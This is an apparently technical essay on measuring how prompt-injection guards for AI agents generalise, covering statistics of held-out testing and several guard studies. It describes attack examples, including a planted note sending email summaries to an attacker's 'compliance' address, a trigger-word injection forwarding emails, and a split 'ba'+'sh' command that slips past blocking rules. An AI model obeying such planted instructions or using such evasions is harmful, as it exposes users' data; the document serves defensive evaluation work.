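The gap between a guard's development and held-out scores is the sum of three parts. D is the score the guard would get on an unlimited supply of cases like the development ones, and H is its score on an unlimited supply like the held-out ones. The first part, the development score minus D, is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on particular cases has inflated the score. The second, D minus H, is the distribution gap, which comes from the difference between the two kinds of case. The third, H minus the held-out score, is sampling error.

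Memorisation can show up in either of the first two parts. A detector that stored whole cases has a large adaptivity gap, because it would fail on new cases from the same generator. Detector A has no adaptivity gap, because it would catch every attack that the development templates and verbs could produce, making its D 100%. Its entire loss on new verbs therefore falls in the distribution gap. Any loss from harder cases falls there too, so the formula can't separate the two losses.

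### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Recht and colleagues faced this problem with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. Many people suspected that tuning on the same test images for so long had inflated the scores. The team gathered 10,000 new images from the photo site Flickr, ImageNet's source, and followed the original selection process as closely as they could.

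Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, with the best classifier dropping from 83% to 72%. Sampling error could not explain the drop, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point.

The team could not tell the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap by testing a single classifier, so they compared dozens from different years. Later classifiers had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so if adaptation explained their high scores, their lead should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, the rankings largely held, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against growing overfitting, although tuning might still have inflated every score by the same amount.

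Accuracy depended heavily on how the images were selected. Crowd workers had marked whether each candidate image belonged to its class, and Recht and colleagues built three test sets that differed in how often workers had said yes. All three contained correctly labelled images from the same source, yet average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original test to 2.1 points above it.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found a statistical bias in how the retest had matched its images to the originals. After they remeasured the selection frequencies and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

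A guard's builders can apply the comparison across models to successive versions of their guard. If the versions keep improving on the development set while their held-out scores stay flat, the later tuning has probably overfitted to the development cases. Guards are less certain to keep their rankings than image classifiers were, because rankings don't always transfer between agent benchmarks.

### The adjusted delta

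A reference guard gives a more direct check on difficulty. The builders run a second guard, tuned on neither set, on both. An LLM judge would do, if its developers wrote its prompt before either set existed. The reference has had no chance to memorise the development cases, so its delta estimates how much harder the held-out set is. The adjusted delta subtracts that estimate:

adjusted delta = (guard's development score − guard's held-out score) − (reference's development score − reference's held-out score).

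Suppose the reference catches 80% of the development attacks and 68% of the held-out ones. Its delta is 12 points, so the guard's adjusted delta is 27 − 12 = 15 points. This is how much the guard's lead over the reference shrinks, from 18 points on the development attacks to 3 on the held-out ones. Much of what the builders gained by tuning did not carry over to new cases.

The subtraction is valid only if harder cases lower both guards' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful near 100%. A guard at 80% catches many more cases by a narrow margin than a guard at 98%, so its score can fall further when the cases get harder. Recht and colleagues found that a probit scale fitted their data better than raw percentages. This scale converts each score to the matching point on a normal curve, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%.

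On that scale, the reference falls from 0.84 to 0.47, a drop of 0.37. The same drop would take the guard from 2.05 to 1.68, a score of 95%. Harder cases would then explain only about 3 of the guard's 27 points, leaving 24 unexplained instead of 15. Because the guard's development score is so close to the ceiling, it makes sense to report both figures.

A contaminated reference can bias the adjusted delta in either direction. If the development attacks come from a public benchmark that was in the reference's training data, the reference's development score is too high and its delta too large, so the adjusted delta makes the guard look better than it is. If the reference has seen the held-out cases instead, its delta is too small and the guard looks worse than it is.

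The two guards may also fail on different kinds of input. A small classifier that reads only the first part of a text might fail on long documents that an LLM judge handles easily. Testing two or three reference guards of different kinds will show whether the estimate of difficulty depends on which one is used. Each guard also needs a similar false-positive rate on both sets, or a shifted threshold will look like a change in difficulty.

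Even with a perfect reference, the adjusted delta would measure more than memorisation. It would still include losses like Detector B's on deletion attacks, which that guard was not designed to handle.

### Why a delta of zero is not enough

A guard that flags half of all cases at random has an expected delta of zero, because it has no skill to lose on new cases.

High scores with a zero delta can also be misleading. If the held-out cases leaked to the builders, the guard may have memorised both sets. If the held-out cases are easier than the development cases, they can offset the drop in score caused by memorising the development set.

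A report should therefore give the held-out recall and false-positive rate alongside the gap, since these usually matter more to someone choosing a guard. If two guards have equal false-positive rates, one whose recall falls from 98% to 85% is still a better choice than one whose recall stays at 60%.

### Margins of error

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ independent cases, the usual margin is

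1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

If a guardrail scores 98 out of 100 on the development set and 71 out of 100 on the held-out set, the standard error of the difference is 0.047 and the margin of error is 9 points. The gap is therefore roughly 18 to 36 points, with a central estimate of 27. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. Halving the margin would require four times as many cases in each set.

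The formula treats every case as a separate piece of evidence, but generated cases come in groups. If a guard catches one variant of a template, it will probably catch the others. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 when variants of the same template are no more alike in outcome than any other cases, and 1 when they all succeed or fail together. With m variants per template, the variance of the score grows by the design effect:

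design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 attacks in each set carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of √5.5, about 2.35, which makes the delta 27 ± 22.

Adding new templates narrows the interval, while generating more variants of existing ones hardly helps. With ten templates and the same correlation, 1,000 variants of each would give 10,000 cases but only as much information as about 20 independent ones.

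Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect using real model outputs on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from between 10 and 100 templates and scored a small maths model on them.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | How often an ordinary 95% interval held the true score | The same, when resampling whole templates |
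|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about equally wide in every row, so a reader of the published score would have had no warning. The correlation between variants was about 0.74. If it also held for the guard above, the margin would widen from 22 points to 26.

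The correlation to use depends on how the cases are grouped. When Qiu grouped the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified by software project, the correlation was only about 0.04. Testers can estimate the correlation before a test from earlier results on similar cases. Qiu used estimates from separate pilot data to widen the ordinary intervals, and the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the grouped designs.

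The groups also have to match where the cases actually came from. Qiu first split the maths templates into pilot and held-out parts within each difficulty level. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions, so most of the roughly 35 questions in the pilot also appeared in the held-out part at another level. Qiu then split the templates by original question instead.

### Resampling by family

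Builders can resample whole families to get the wider interval without estimating a correlation. They draw families at random from the held-out set, with replacement, until they have as many as the set contains, and include every case from a family each time they draw it. They compute the score on this new set, repeat the process several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For a delta, they resample the development and held-out families separately each time and subtract the two scores.

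This method, the cluster bootstrap, needs a fair number of families. In the table above, its intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. On SWE-bench, where Qiu drew 40 tasks from a few software projects, they did so 82% of the time with four projects, 53% with two, and never with one, because a single project gives no information about how much projects differ. Three attack families are enough to report a result for each, but too few to support a confidence interval for attacks in general.

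A model that samples its answers may give a different verdict each time it runs the same case. These repeated runs also form a group, so running 100 cases five times does not give 500 independent results. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for this kind of analysis and cites earlier work by Miller, reports that allowing for such repeats can more than triple the standard error.

### Comparing two guards on the same cases

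Suppose Guard A catches 71 of 100 held-out attacks and Guard B catches 80 of the same 100. Many of the same attacks are probably hard for both guards, which would make their results correlated. If we treat the results as independent samples anyway, the difference is 9 ± 12 points, which is compatible with no difference.

A paired comparison compares the two guards' results on each attack. Suppose B caught 10 attacks that A missed, A caught 1 that B missed, and they agreed on the other 89. Each attack then counts as +1, −1 or 0, and the margin of error is calculated from the spread of those 100 values. The difference is now 9 ± 6 points. An exact test uses only the 11 disagreements. If the guards were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1, in either direction, would occur about 1.2% of the time.

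The adjusted delta benefits in the same way, because the guard and the reference run on the same cases. If the builders treat all four scores as independent, the adjusted delta of 15 points has a margin of 15 points. If both guards miss the same 2 development attacks, and 24 held-out attacks defeat them both, pairing cuts the margin to about 10. Related templates would widen it again, so the builders should resample whole families and keep the two guards' results together.

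### Small tests and perfect scores

The usual margins of error are unreliable on small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true scores and between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When a system gets every question right or every one wrong, the formula gives a margin of zero, as though the result were certain.

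They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for independent questions. For a score p on n cases, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

Agent Memory Guard, a project of the security organisation OWASP, screens what an agent writes to and reads from its long-term memory. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that, in a 55-case benchmark, the guard caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of the 15 benign samples.

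The recall is 92.5%, with a Wilson interval of about 80% to 97%. The ordinary formula would give 84% to 101%, but recall cannot exceed 100%.

The guard passed all 15 benign samples, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 18% on its false-positive rate. A guard with a true rate of f would pass 15 cases in a row with probability (1 − f)^15, which equals 0.05 when f = 0.18. The result is compatible with a guard that never raises a false alarm and with one that flags more than one benign entry in six. To show a rate below 1% by the same method, the guard would have to pass about 300 benign cases without an error.

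These intervals assume independent cases drawn at random from the attacks a user would meet. The project curated its 40 attacks by hand, and two of the three misses had the same cause. The detector matches only access tokens of a fixed length, and both missed tokens were slightly longer. If the benchmark had included ten more such tokens, recall would have fallen to 74%. The intervals also don't show whether the guard's rules were fitted to the benchmark, since a guard that had perfectly memorised it would also have a narrow interval.

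The third miss was a large block of data just under the guard's size limit. A second check, for sudden growth, would have caught it in production, but the benchmark starts each case with an empty history. The guard caught 80% of the size attacks and missed one, so there were five in total. The Wilson interval for 4 of 5 is 38% to 96%. Scores for individual attack types are often based on samples this small.

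### How repeated looks use up a held-out set

A held-out score is a fair estimate only if the guard does not depend on the held-out cases. The guard begins to depend on them once the builders look at a score, change the guard and test it again, even if they never read the cases.

Suppose a builder tries 20 versions of a guard on the same 100 attacks, and every version has a true recall of 70%. If each version's misses are independent of the others', the best of the 20 will score about 78% by luck. A builder who keeps that version and reports its score will overstate its recall by about 8 points. Real versions tend to miss many of the same attacks, which makes the effect smaller.

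Combining many small choices inflates the held-out score more. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could beat 50% accuracy on fresh data. They split the points into a training half and a held-out half. Then they kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier by vote. It scored over 63% on both halves but about 50% on fresh data.

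When a guard's builders write hundreds of keyword rules and keep those that also work on the held-out set, they turn it into a second development set. The gap between the development and held-out scores then looks excellent, because the builders chose rules that work on both sets.

The damage depends on how much information the feedback contains. Dwork and colleagues show that if the feedback so far could have taken K different forms, the chance of a misleading result is at most K times the chance for a guard chosen in advance. Five exact scores on a 100-case set can take about 10 billion forms, while five pass-or-fail answers can take only 32. These numbers give only upper limits on the risk, but they show why releasing less information helps.

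### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the builders and the held-out set. The builders can study the development set freely. The program compares each version's two scores and reveals something about the held-out set only when they disagree:

```
limit = T + noise(2s)
for each guard version submitted:
    if budget < 1: stop answering
    dev  = score on the development set
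    held = score on the held-out set
    if |held - dev| > limit + noise(4s):
        budget = budget - 1
        limit  = T + noise(2s)
        report held + noise(s)
    else:
        report dev
```

T is the tolerated difference, such as 4 points, and s sets the size of the random noise. If a version scores 95% in development and 93% on the held-out set, the program will usually return 95%, which confirms only that the two scores are close. If another version scores 98% in development and 71% on the held-out set, the program returns a score near 71% and deducts one from the budget. When the budget runs out, the builders need a new held-out set.

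The noise makes each reply almost independent of any single held-out case, a property called differential privacy, so the builders can't gradually fit the guard to those cases. In the random-label experiment, the program's replies stayed close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried real information about the label, and the same procedure still found a good classifier.

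The theory allows very many questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting, but the proven guarantee needs far more data than any guard test has. For 100 versions, a limit of 10 questions that reveal overfitting, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 55 million held-out cases. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 held-out points and less noise than the proof requires. They say the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

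Builders of guard tests often make the held-out set different from the development cases on purpose, with new words or attack families, so most versions may show a gap larger than T, and each of those would use up part of the budget. The method therefore works better with a held-out set drawn from the same source as the development cases than with one designed to be unfamiliar.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for competitions, where many teams submit entries and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. In terms of a guard's score, it works as follows:

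1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 5 points.
2. The organiser scores the first guard on the held-out set and publishes the result, rounded to the nearest step.
3. For each later version, the organiser computes the score privately and compares it with the published best.
4. If the new score beats the published best by more than one step, the organiser rounds it and publishes it as the new best.
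5. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best score.

Suppose four versions score 71%, 73%, 69% and 77%, but the team sees 70%, 70%, 70% and 75%. It never learns that the second version did slightly better than the first, so it can't combine small, lucky gains.

Choosing the step size in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't require this. It compares the new entry with the previous best entry on each case, as in the paired comparison above, and publishes a new score only if the gain is larger than one standard error of the difference.

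They tested this version against an attacker who submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 labels, the attacker's public score rose quickly, although true accuracy stayed at 50%. The Ladder's scores showed only a small bias. In theory, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 can multiply it by ten. With 4,000 cases, the upper bound on the Ladder's error rises by about 13% over the same range.

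Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a platform for such competitions, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so this result shows only that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the attack.

The Ladder may help explain the ImageNet result. Blum and Hardt note that people already follow something like it when they use a test set only to check whether a new system clearly beats the old best. Recht and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why years of reuse did so little damage.

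The protection weakens if one team enters under several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require a test set ten times as large.

### A frozen split in practice

Wahi describes a simpler arrangement in a system that uses language models to rewrite an agent's instructions. A coordinating program runs the full test suite once and splits it into training and held-out cases, with the same proportion of passes and failures in each. The split stays fixed. The models that diagnose failures and propose changes are given only training cases. After each round, the program extracts only the total held-out pass rate. It keeps or rejects a change according to the training pass rate, and warns if that rate rises while the held-out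 rate does not.

The largest suite had 100 contract-editing cases, split into 81 for training and 19 held out. One optimisation run raised the training pass rate by 11.1 points and the held-out rate by 10.5. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence, and claims generalisation only for this suite.

The score rose by 9 cases out of 81 on the development set and by 2 out of 19 on the held-out set. Wahi reports single runs, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case, so the held-out gain is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Even if the new instructions fixed two held-out cases and broke none, a paired test could not distinguish the improvement from chance, because two equally good versions that disagreed on two cases would split them 2 to 0, in one direction or the other, half the time. The result is consistent with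 real generalisation but is weak evidence for it.

The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the split, since its written protocol limits held-out sets to 8 cases but this run used 19. Wahi's other held-out sets have four to eight cases, so one case changes the score by 12 to 25 percentage points, and Wahi uses these scores only to detect gross failures. For suites with fewer than 20 cases, the system doesn't hold any out.

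## Experiments that freeze a guard and then test it on new cases

In *Who Guards the Guard?*, Quincozes, Souza and colleagues (2026) tested three guards on attacks they had written while building the guards, then froze the guards and tested them on new attacks. The best guard stopped every attack in the first test and fewer than half in the second. The study is small and comes from an undergraduate research workshop at a Brazilian security conference, but the team recorded enough about each run to show why the score fell.

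### A hybrid guard whose LLM never ran

The guards screen what passes between an agent and three tools, which read files, inspect web addresses and process spreadsheets. Quincozes and colleagues compared four conditions:

- With no guard, tool arguments and outputs pass through unchecked.
- The rule-based guard blocks forbidden file types, private network addresses, overlong arguments and similar violations before a tool runs. Afterwards, it neutralises known injection phrases, secrets and spreadsheet formulas in the output.
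- The LLM-only guard asks a language model to cut the arguments down to what the task needs, and then to remove any instructions from the output. If the model fails to return a valid answer, the original text goes through unchanged.
- The hybrid guard applies the rules first. A router then looks for suspicious patterns and calls the LLM guard only if it finds one.

The development set had 19 attacks and 4 benign cases. Six attacks were ordinary injections, eight broke structural rules (for example, by using a file path outside the permitted folder), and five were attempts to manipulate the guard itself. The team ran every case twice with each of six guard models, so the 19 attacks produced 228 executions per condition.

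The team then froze the guards' code and prompts and wrote 42 new attacks, three for each of 14 attack types. They also wrote 20 hard benign cases, including quoted injections, security vocabulary and long reports. To decide whether each attack had succeeded, a separate program looked for unique marker strings, without using any of the guards' own detection patterns. The main analysis covers four of the six guard models, run three times each, because usage limits left the results for the other two incomplete.

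| Condition | Attack success, development | Attack success, held-out | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89.5% | 100% | 10.5 points |
| Rules | 15.8% | 54.8% | 39.0 points |
| LLM only (same four models in both columns) | 40.8% | 50.6% | 9.8 points |
| Hybrid | 0% | 54.8% | 54.8 points |

The hybrid let through 23 of the 42 new attacks, the same 23 as the rule-based guard alone, because its router never called the LLM guard in 744 executions on the held-out cases. The team had written the router's patterns alongside the development attacks, and nothing in the new cases matched them.

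The rules' own failures rose by 39 points, which accounts for most of the hybrid's 55-point rise. The other 16 points come from the hybrid losing its entire development lead over the rules. Quincozes and colleagues could explain this result because they logged which layer inspected each case, a practice they recommend.

The LLM-only guard failed to return a valid answer in 33 of its 744 held-out runs. The published counts imply that these failures affected 6.5% of attack runs and none of the 240 benign runs, and that the attack succeeded every time the guard failed. The guard also removed required content in 12 of 60 benign runs with one Llama model and 7 of 60 with the other, but in none with OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models.

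*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a defence that updates itself after seeing attacks, and its blocking rules also fit the observed attacks too closely. One version of the defence generates both blocking rules and a written policy for the agent, and another generates only the policy. Against one type of adaptive attack, the version with both had an attack success rate of 7.3% on the cases it had learned from and 12.1% on held-out cases. The policy-only version had a rate of 11.0% on the cases it had learned from and 4.8% on held-out cases, so the held-out cases don't seem to have been harder in general.

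In one of these attacks, the attacker stored "ba" and "sh" in separate variables and joined them to run bash, a program that executes commands. None of the 18 generated rules matched, because the final command did not contain the word "bash". With the policy alone, the agent explained what the command would expand to and refused to run it.

### What 0 successes in 228 runs can show

If the 228 development runs of the hybrid had been 228 independent attacks, a result of zero successes would put a 95% upper bound of 1.3% on its true failure rate. But there were only 19 distinct attacks, each run 12 times. The rules give the same answer every time, and the guard models ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes their answers as repeatable as possible. The bound for 19 attacks is

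1 − 0.05^(1/19) ≈ 0.146, or about 15%.

Even this figure is generous, because it assumes that nobody had tuned the hybrid on those 19 attacks.

The held-out result of 23 of 42 attacks is also uncertain, with a Wilson interval of about 40% to 69%. If the three variants of each attack type had a correlation of 0.5, the 42 attacks would carry as much information as 21 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 34% to 74%. The lower end is still more than twice the 15% bound, so the small number of cases doesn't explain the difference between the two tests.

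### Were the new attacks harder?

Some of the rise could come from harder attacks. Two of the 19 development attacks failed even without a guard, while all 42 held-out attacks succeeded. The LLM-only guard can serve as the reference for an adjusted delta, because its prompts follow an existing design and don't contain lists of attack patterns. Its attack success rate rose by 9.8 points on the same four models, which gives the hybrid an adjusted delta of

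54.8 − 9.8 = 45.0 points.

The estimate of difficulty depends heavily on the guard model:

| Guard model | Development | Held-out | Change | Hybrid's adjusted delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.4% | 38.1% | −9.3 points | 64 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% | 42.9% | +0.8 points | 54 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 36.8% | 59.5% | +22.7 points | 32 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36.8% | 61.9% | +25.1 points | 30 points |

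The new attacks were easier for one Llama model and much harder for the GPT-OSS models. The confidence interval for the LLM-only guard's average held-out score runs from 39% to 63%, which includes its development score of 41%, so the new attacks may not have been harder overall. But even with the reference least favourable to the overfitting explanation, a gap of 30 points remains.

Differences in percentage points can mislead this close to 0%, and the probit scale has no finite value for a score of exactly 0%. Even if the hybrid's true development rate had been 15%, the references' average shift on the probit scale would raise it to just over 20%, far below 55%.

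A guard's false-positive rate can be misleading when it is measured on cases like those used in development. *StepShield* (2026) tests guards that monitor an agent's steps. One of its test sets contains harmless runs generated from the templates that the builders had used to develop their detection patterns. A pattern-based guard flagged 18.6% of these runs and an LLM judge flagged 36.4%. On a held-out set of harmless runs made from new templates, the pattern-based guard's rate rose to 77.8%, while the judge's fell to 5.6%.

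According to the paper, the familiar templates had made the harmless runs artificially easy for the pattern-based guard and artificially hard for the judge. With the judge as the reference, the pattern-based guard's adjusted delta would be 90 points, although its false-positive rate rose by only 59 points. Different things made cases hard for the two guards, so neither guard's results give a useful estimate of how hard the new cases were for the other.

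### Freezing by hash

Quincozes and colleagues identified their frozen files with SHA-256, a standard hash function. An experiment that uses hashes to freeze a guard has five steps:

1. The builders finish tuning and fix the code, prompts, model versions and thresholds.
2. They hash these files, along with the program that will score the results, and publish the hashes.
3. Someone writes the held-out cases, preferably without access to the guard or the development set.
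4. The builders run the frozen guard on the new cases and report the result, whatever it is.
5. If they change the guard in response, those cases become part of the development set.

A hash proves that two files are identical, but it doesn't show when they were made. A builder could change the guard after seeing the test and then hash the new version. Publishing the hash with an independent registry before anyone writes the test cases would rule this out. Quincozes and colleagues put their hashes in the same public repository as their results, so readers mostly have to trust the team's account of whether the guard was frozen before the cases were written.

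Hashing a prompt does not freeze a model that runs on another company's servers, because the provider can change the model. A hosted model may also give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) reports a guard's scores before and after its builders responded to a test. After they removed shortcuts that relied on tags in the test files, the guard blocked 124 of 132 attacks and none of 120 benign calls. They then added five rules, and the guard blocked all 132 attacks. The paper labels the two phases separately. The second score shows that the added rules work on the cases that prompted them, but only the first is evidence about how the guard handles new attacks.

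Researchers can also freeze the test cases. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) fixed 64 agent steps and a set of edits to them before making 960 new calls to guards, so the researchers could not choose examples after seeing how the edits changed the verdicts. But they had already seen the labels and some earlier guard outputs, and the paper states that "frozen" does not mean preregistered or representative of the full benchmark.

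### New business tools, same attack writers

A small difference between development and held-out scores is weak evidence of generalisation if both sets of cases come from the same source. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) studies defences against encoded jailbreaks of vision-language models, which read both images and text. After tuning on the first 100 harmful behaviours from one source, the researchers reran their main experiment on the next 100, covering every combination of guard, condition and target model. They did not repeat the follow-up tests, such as those with adaptive attackers. Only two of 32 comparisons differed at the 5% significance level, about as many as expected by chance, and neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

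However, with only 100 behaviours in each set, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points. The result suggests that the researchers hadn't just fitted their choices to the first 100 behaviours, but it isn't evidence about behaviours from another source.

Dingeto and Leeney (2026) made a larger change in *AgentRedBench*, a benchmark of 215 scenarios in which an agent uses business services, called integrations, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A language model writes a new injection for each run. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account owner. In a planted note, the attacker claims that summaries now go to a "compliance" address, which belongs to the attacker.

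Dingeto and Leeney's guard, AgentRedGuard, is a classifier with 142 million parameters that checks each tool output before it reaches the agent. They assembled 3,730 tool outputs from benchmark runs and synthetic benign examples, and trained the guard on 2,823. They kept all attacks from four integrations (Slack, Linear, Salesforce and a calendar) out of the training data and chose the threshold on separate validation data. They also trained three variants, each without one of the three main attack types, and tested the main guard on attacks written by models that had contributed nothing to its training.

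| New in the test | Recall | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Four integrations | 99.2% | 133 |
| Attack type: a malicious link in the agent's reply | 87.0% | 146 |
| Attack type: altered message content | 88.6% | 176 |
| Attack type: altered recipient | 81.7% | 338 |
| Attack writer: GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% | 269 |
| Attack writer: Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 90 |
| Attacks that start in one integration and act in another | 88.2% | 220 |

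The paper's main result, 99.2%, comes from the easiest of these tests. The same two Claude models wrote both the training attacks and the attacks on the held-out integrations, using the same definitions. Dingeto and Leeney say the attacks share surface signatures, such as audit-log markers, governance footers and invented compliance domains. A guard that learned these signatures from Gmail attacks could use them to detect Slack attacks without identifying what those attacks were meant to do.

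The same 133 attacks were not easy for guards in general. Of four released guards, two caught none, one caught 2, and the best caught 13 while flagging 15 of 110 benign outputs. Dingeto and Leeney attribute these low counts to a lack of tool outputs in the guards' training data. The results also fit the explanation that AgentRedGuard benefited from having seen attacks by the same writers before.

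Recall fell by 9 to 14 points on attacks by new writers. These attacks are a better test of whether the guard had learned one writer's habits, but the user requests and attacker goals were mostly familiar because the new writers worked on 96 of the original 215 scenarios, across all 24 integrations. Leaving out an attack type changes the goal but keeps the original writers. Dingeto and Leeney tested those three variants only on attacks, so they could have missed a change in the variants' false-positive rates.

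The main guard flagged none of 110 benign outputs from ordinary runs and 1 of 404 synthetic benign outputs. The upper bound on the false-positive rate for the ordinary runs is 2.7%. But Dingeto and Leeney held out the benign outputs at random instead of by integration, so these figures measure false alarms on familiar services.

In live runs, AgentRedGuard cut attack success from 86–88% to about 11% on three agent models. The scenarios came from the full set of 215, which also supplied the training data, so these runs aren't a held-out test.

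An earlier experiment by Dingeto and Leeney shows how a perfect held-out score can be misleading. They trained a version of the guard that read both the user's request and the tool output, so that it could compare the two. It caught every held-out attack and raised no false alarms. They then swapped the requests between attack and benign cases. The guard flagged 80% of benign outputs paired with requests from attack cases, but only 60% of attacks paired with requests from benign cases.

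The guard had partly learned which collection each request belonged to. The held-out set had the same flaw as the training set, so the ordinary test could not reveal this shortcut. When Dingeto and Leeney added swapped pairs to the training data, the shortcut disappeared, but the guard stopped using the user's request altogether.

### A threshold carried from email to other documents

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tests a frozen threshold for detecting injections that wait for a trigger. One such injection tells the agent to forward all emails to an attacker when the user says "thanks". The detector, DeFuse, splits a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, scores each window with a small linear classifier, and takes the highest score as the document's score.

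The attacks come from a generator like the one described earlier. It combines 32 sentence patterns, 10 words such as "if" and "when", 24 triggers and 104 malicious requests, which gives 798,720 combinations, not counting optional openings. The team used emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal mail became public, for the benign half of the training data.

The DeFuse test used a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign Enron emails and applied it unchanged to four other collections. Every document was cropped to 100 words, and half had attacks inserted. DeFuse caught every attack in all five collections, with an AUROC between 0.9996 and 1.0000. It flagged 3.6% of benign documents in the Enron collection and between 5.5% and 8.5% in the other four.

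At full length, the threshold no longer worked. The team set it again on full-length Enron mail and carried it to the other collections:

| Collection | Windows in a document of median length | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 38 | 0.9997 | 5.8% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 38 | 0.9997 | 9.3% |
| C4 (web pages) | 40 | 0.9985 | 17.7% |
| Wikipedia | 193 | 0.9942 | 46.0% |
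| US government reports | 1,335 | 0.9939 | 83.9% |

DeFuse flags a document if any window's score exceeds the threshold. If each window independently has a probability p of a false alarm, a benign document with N windows has a probability 1 − (1 − p)^N of being flagged. Longer documents are therefore more likely to be falsely flagged, even when the detector is equally accurate on every window.

Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the whole failure to length, but the type of text also seems to matter. The Enron result implies a p of about 0.16%. At that rate, the formula predicts false-positive rates of 6% for C4, 26% for Wikipedia and 88% for the government reports. C4's actual rate was nearly three times the prediction, although its median document is about as long as an Enron email. A few very long web pages might explain some of the gap, since the calculation uses only the median length.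 But even when every document had 100 words, Wikipedia's false-positive rate was more than twice Enron's.

The attacks in all five collections came from the same generator as the training attacks. The near-perfect AUROC therefore shows that DeFuse could find familiar attacks in unfamiliar documents. To test unfamiliar attacks, the team split every list in the generator, using 70% of the entries for training and 30% for testing. They did this ten times and removed any text that appeared on both sides. In 100-word emails, DeFuse then caught 88.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.7%, with an AUROC of 0.977.

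Recall thus fell by about 12 points on new wording, though it had not fallen on new documents of the same length. Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that the split changed the wording but not the attackers' goals. In a version of the test without surrounding email text, the AUROC was 0.9999, but they advise against treating that figure as evidence of how well DeFuse would work in practice.

They also retrained released guards on a larger set of generated attacks. They kept each pair of related attacks together in either training or testing, but found that the generator had reused the same malicious requests under different pair numbers. For delayed attacks, they could remove the 6.6% of test cases that overlapped with training. For immediate attacks, every request in the test set also appeared in training, so they reported no detection score.

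The results for each document collection showed the other problem. After one pass through the training data, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had an overall F1 of 0.934 and flagged no harmless Wikipedia text. After three passes, its F1 had risen to 0.941, but it flagged 47% of harmless Wikipedia text. Anyone who chose a version by overall F1 would have picked the worse one for a research assistant that reads encyclopaedia articles.

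Results on documents also did not predict results in live agent runs. DeFuse caught 99.6% of delayed attacks in a document test at a 1% false-positive rate. In live runs, no threshold could give that rate, because many harmless tool outputs scored almost exactly 1. The calibration rule produced a threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate, at which 25.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 34.3% without a guard. When the team allowed 5% false positives, attack success fell to 3.0%.

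### Cases written in a separate model session

A guard's builders can reduce their influence on the test by having someone else write the held-out cases. Zabolotnii (2026) used language models for this. *Trust Is Not a Score* proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules that allows an agent to act only if every mandatory check passes.

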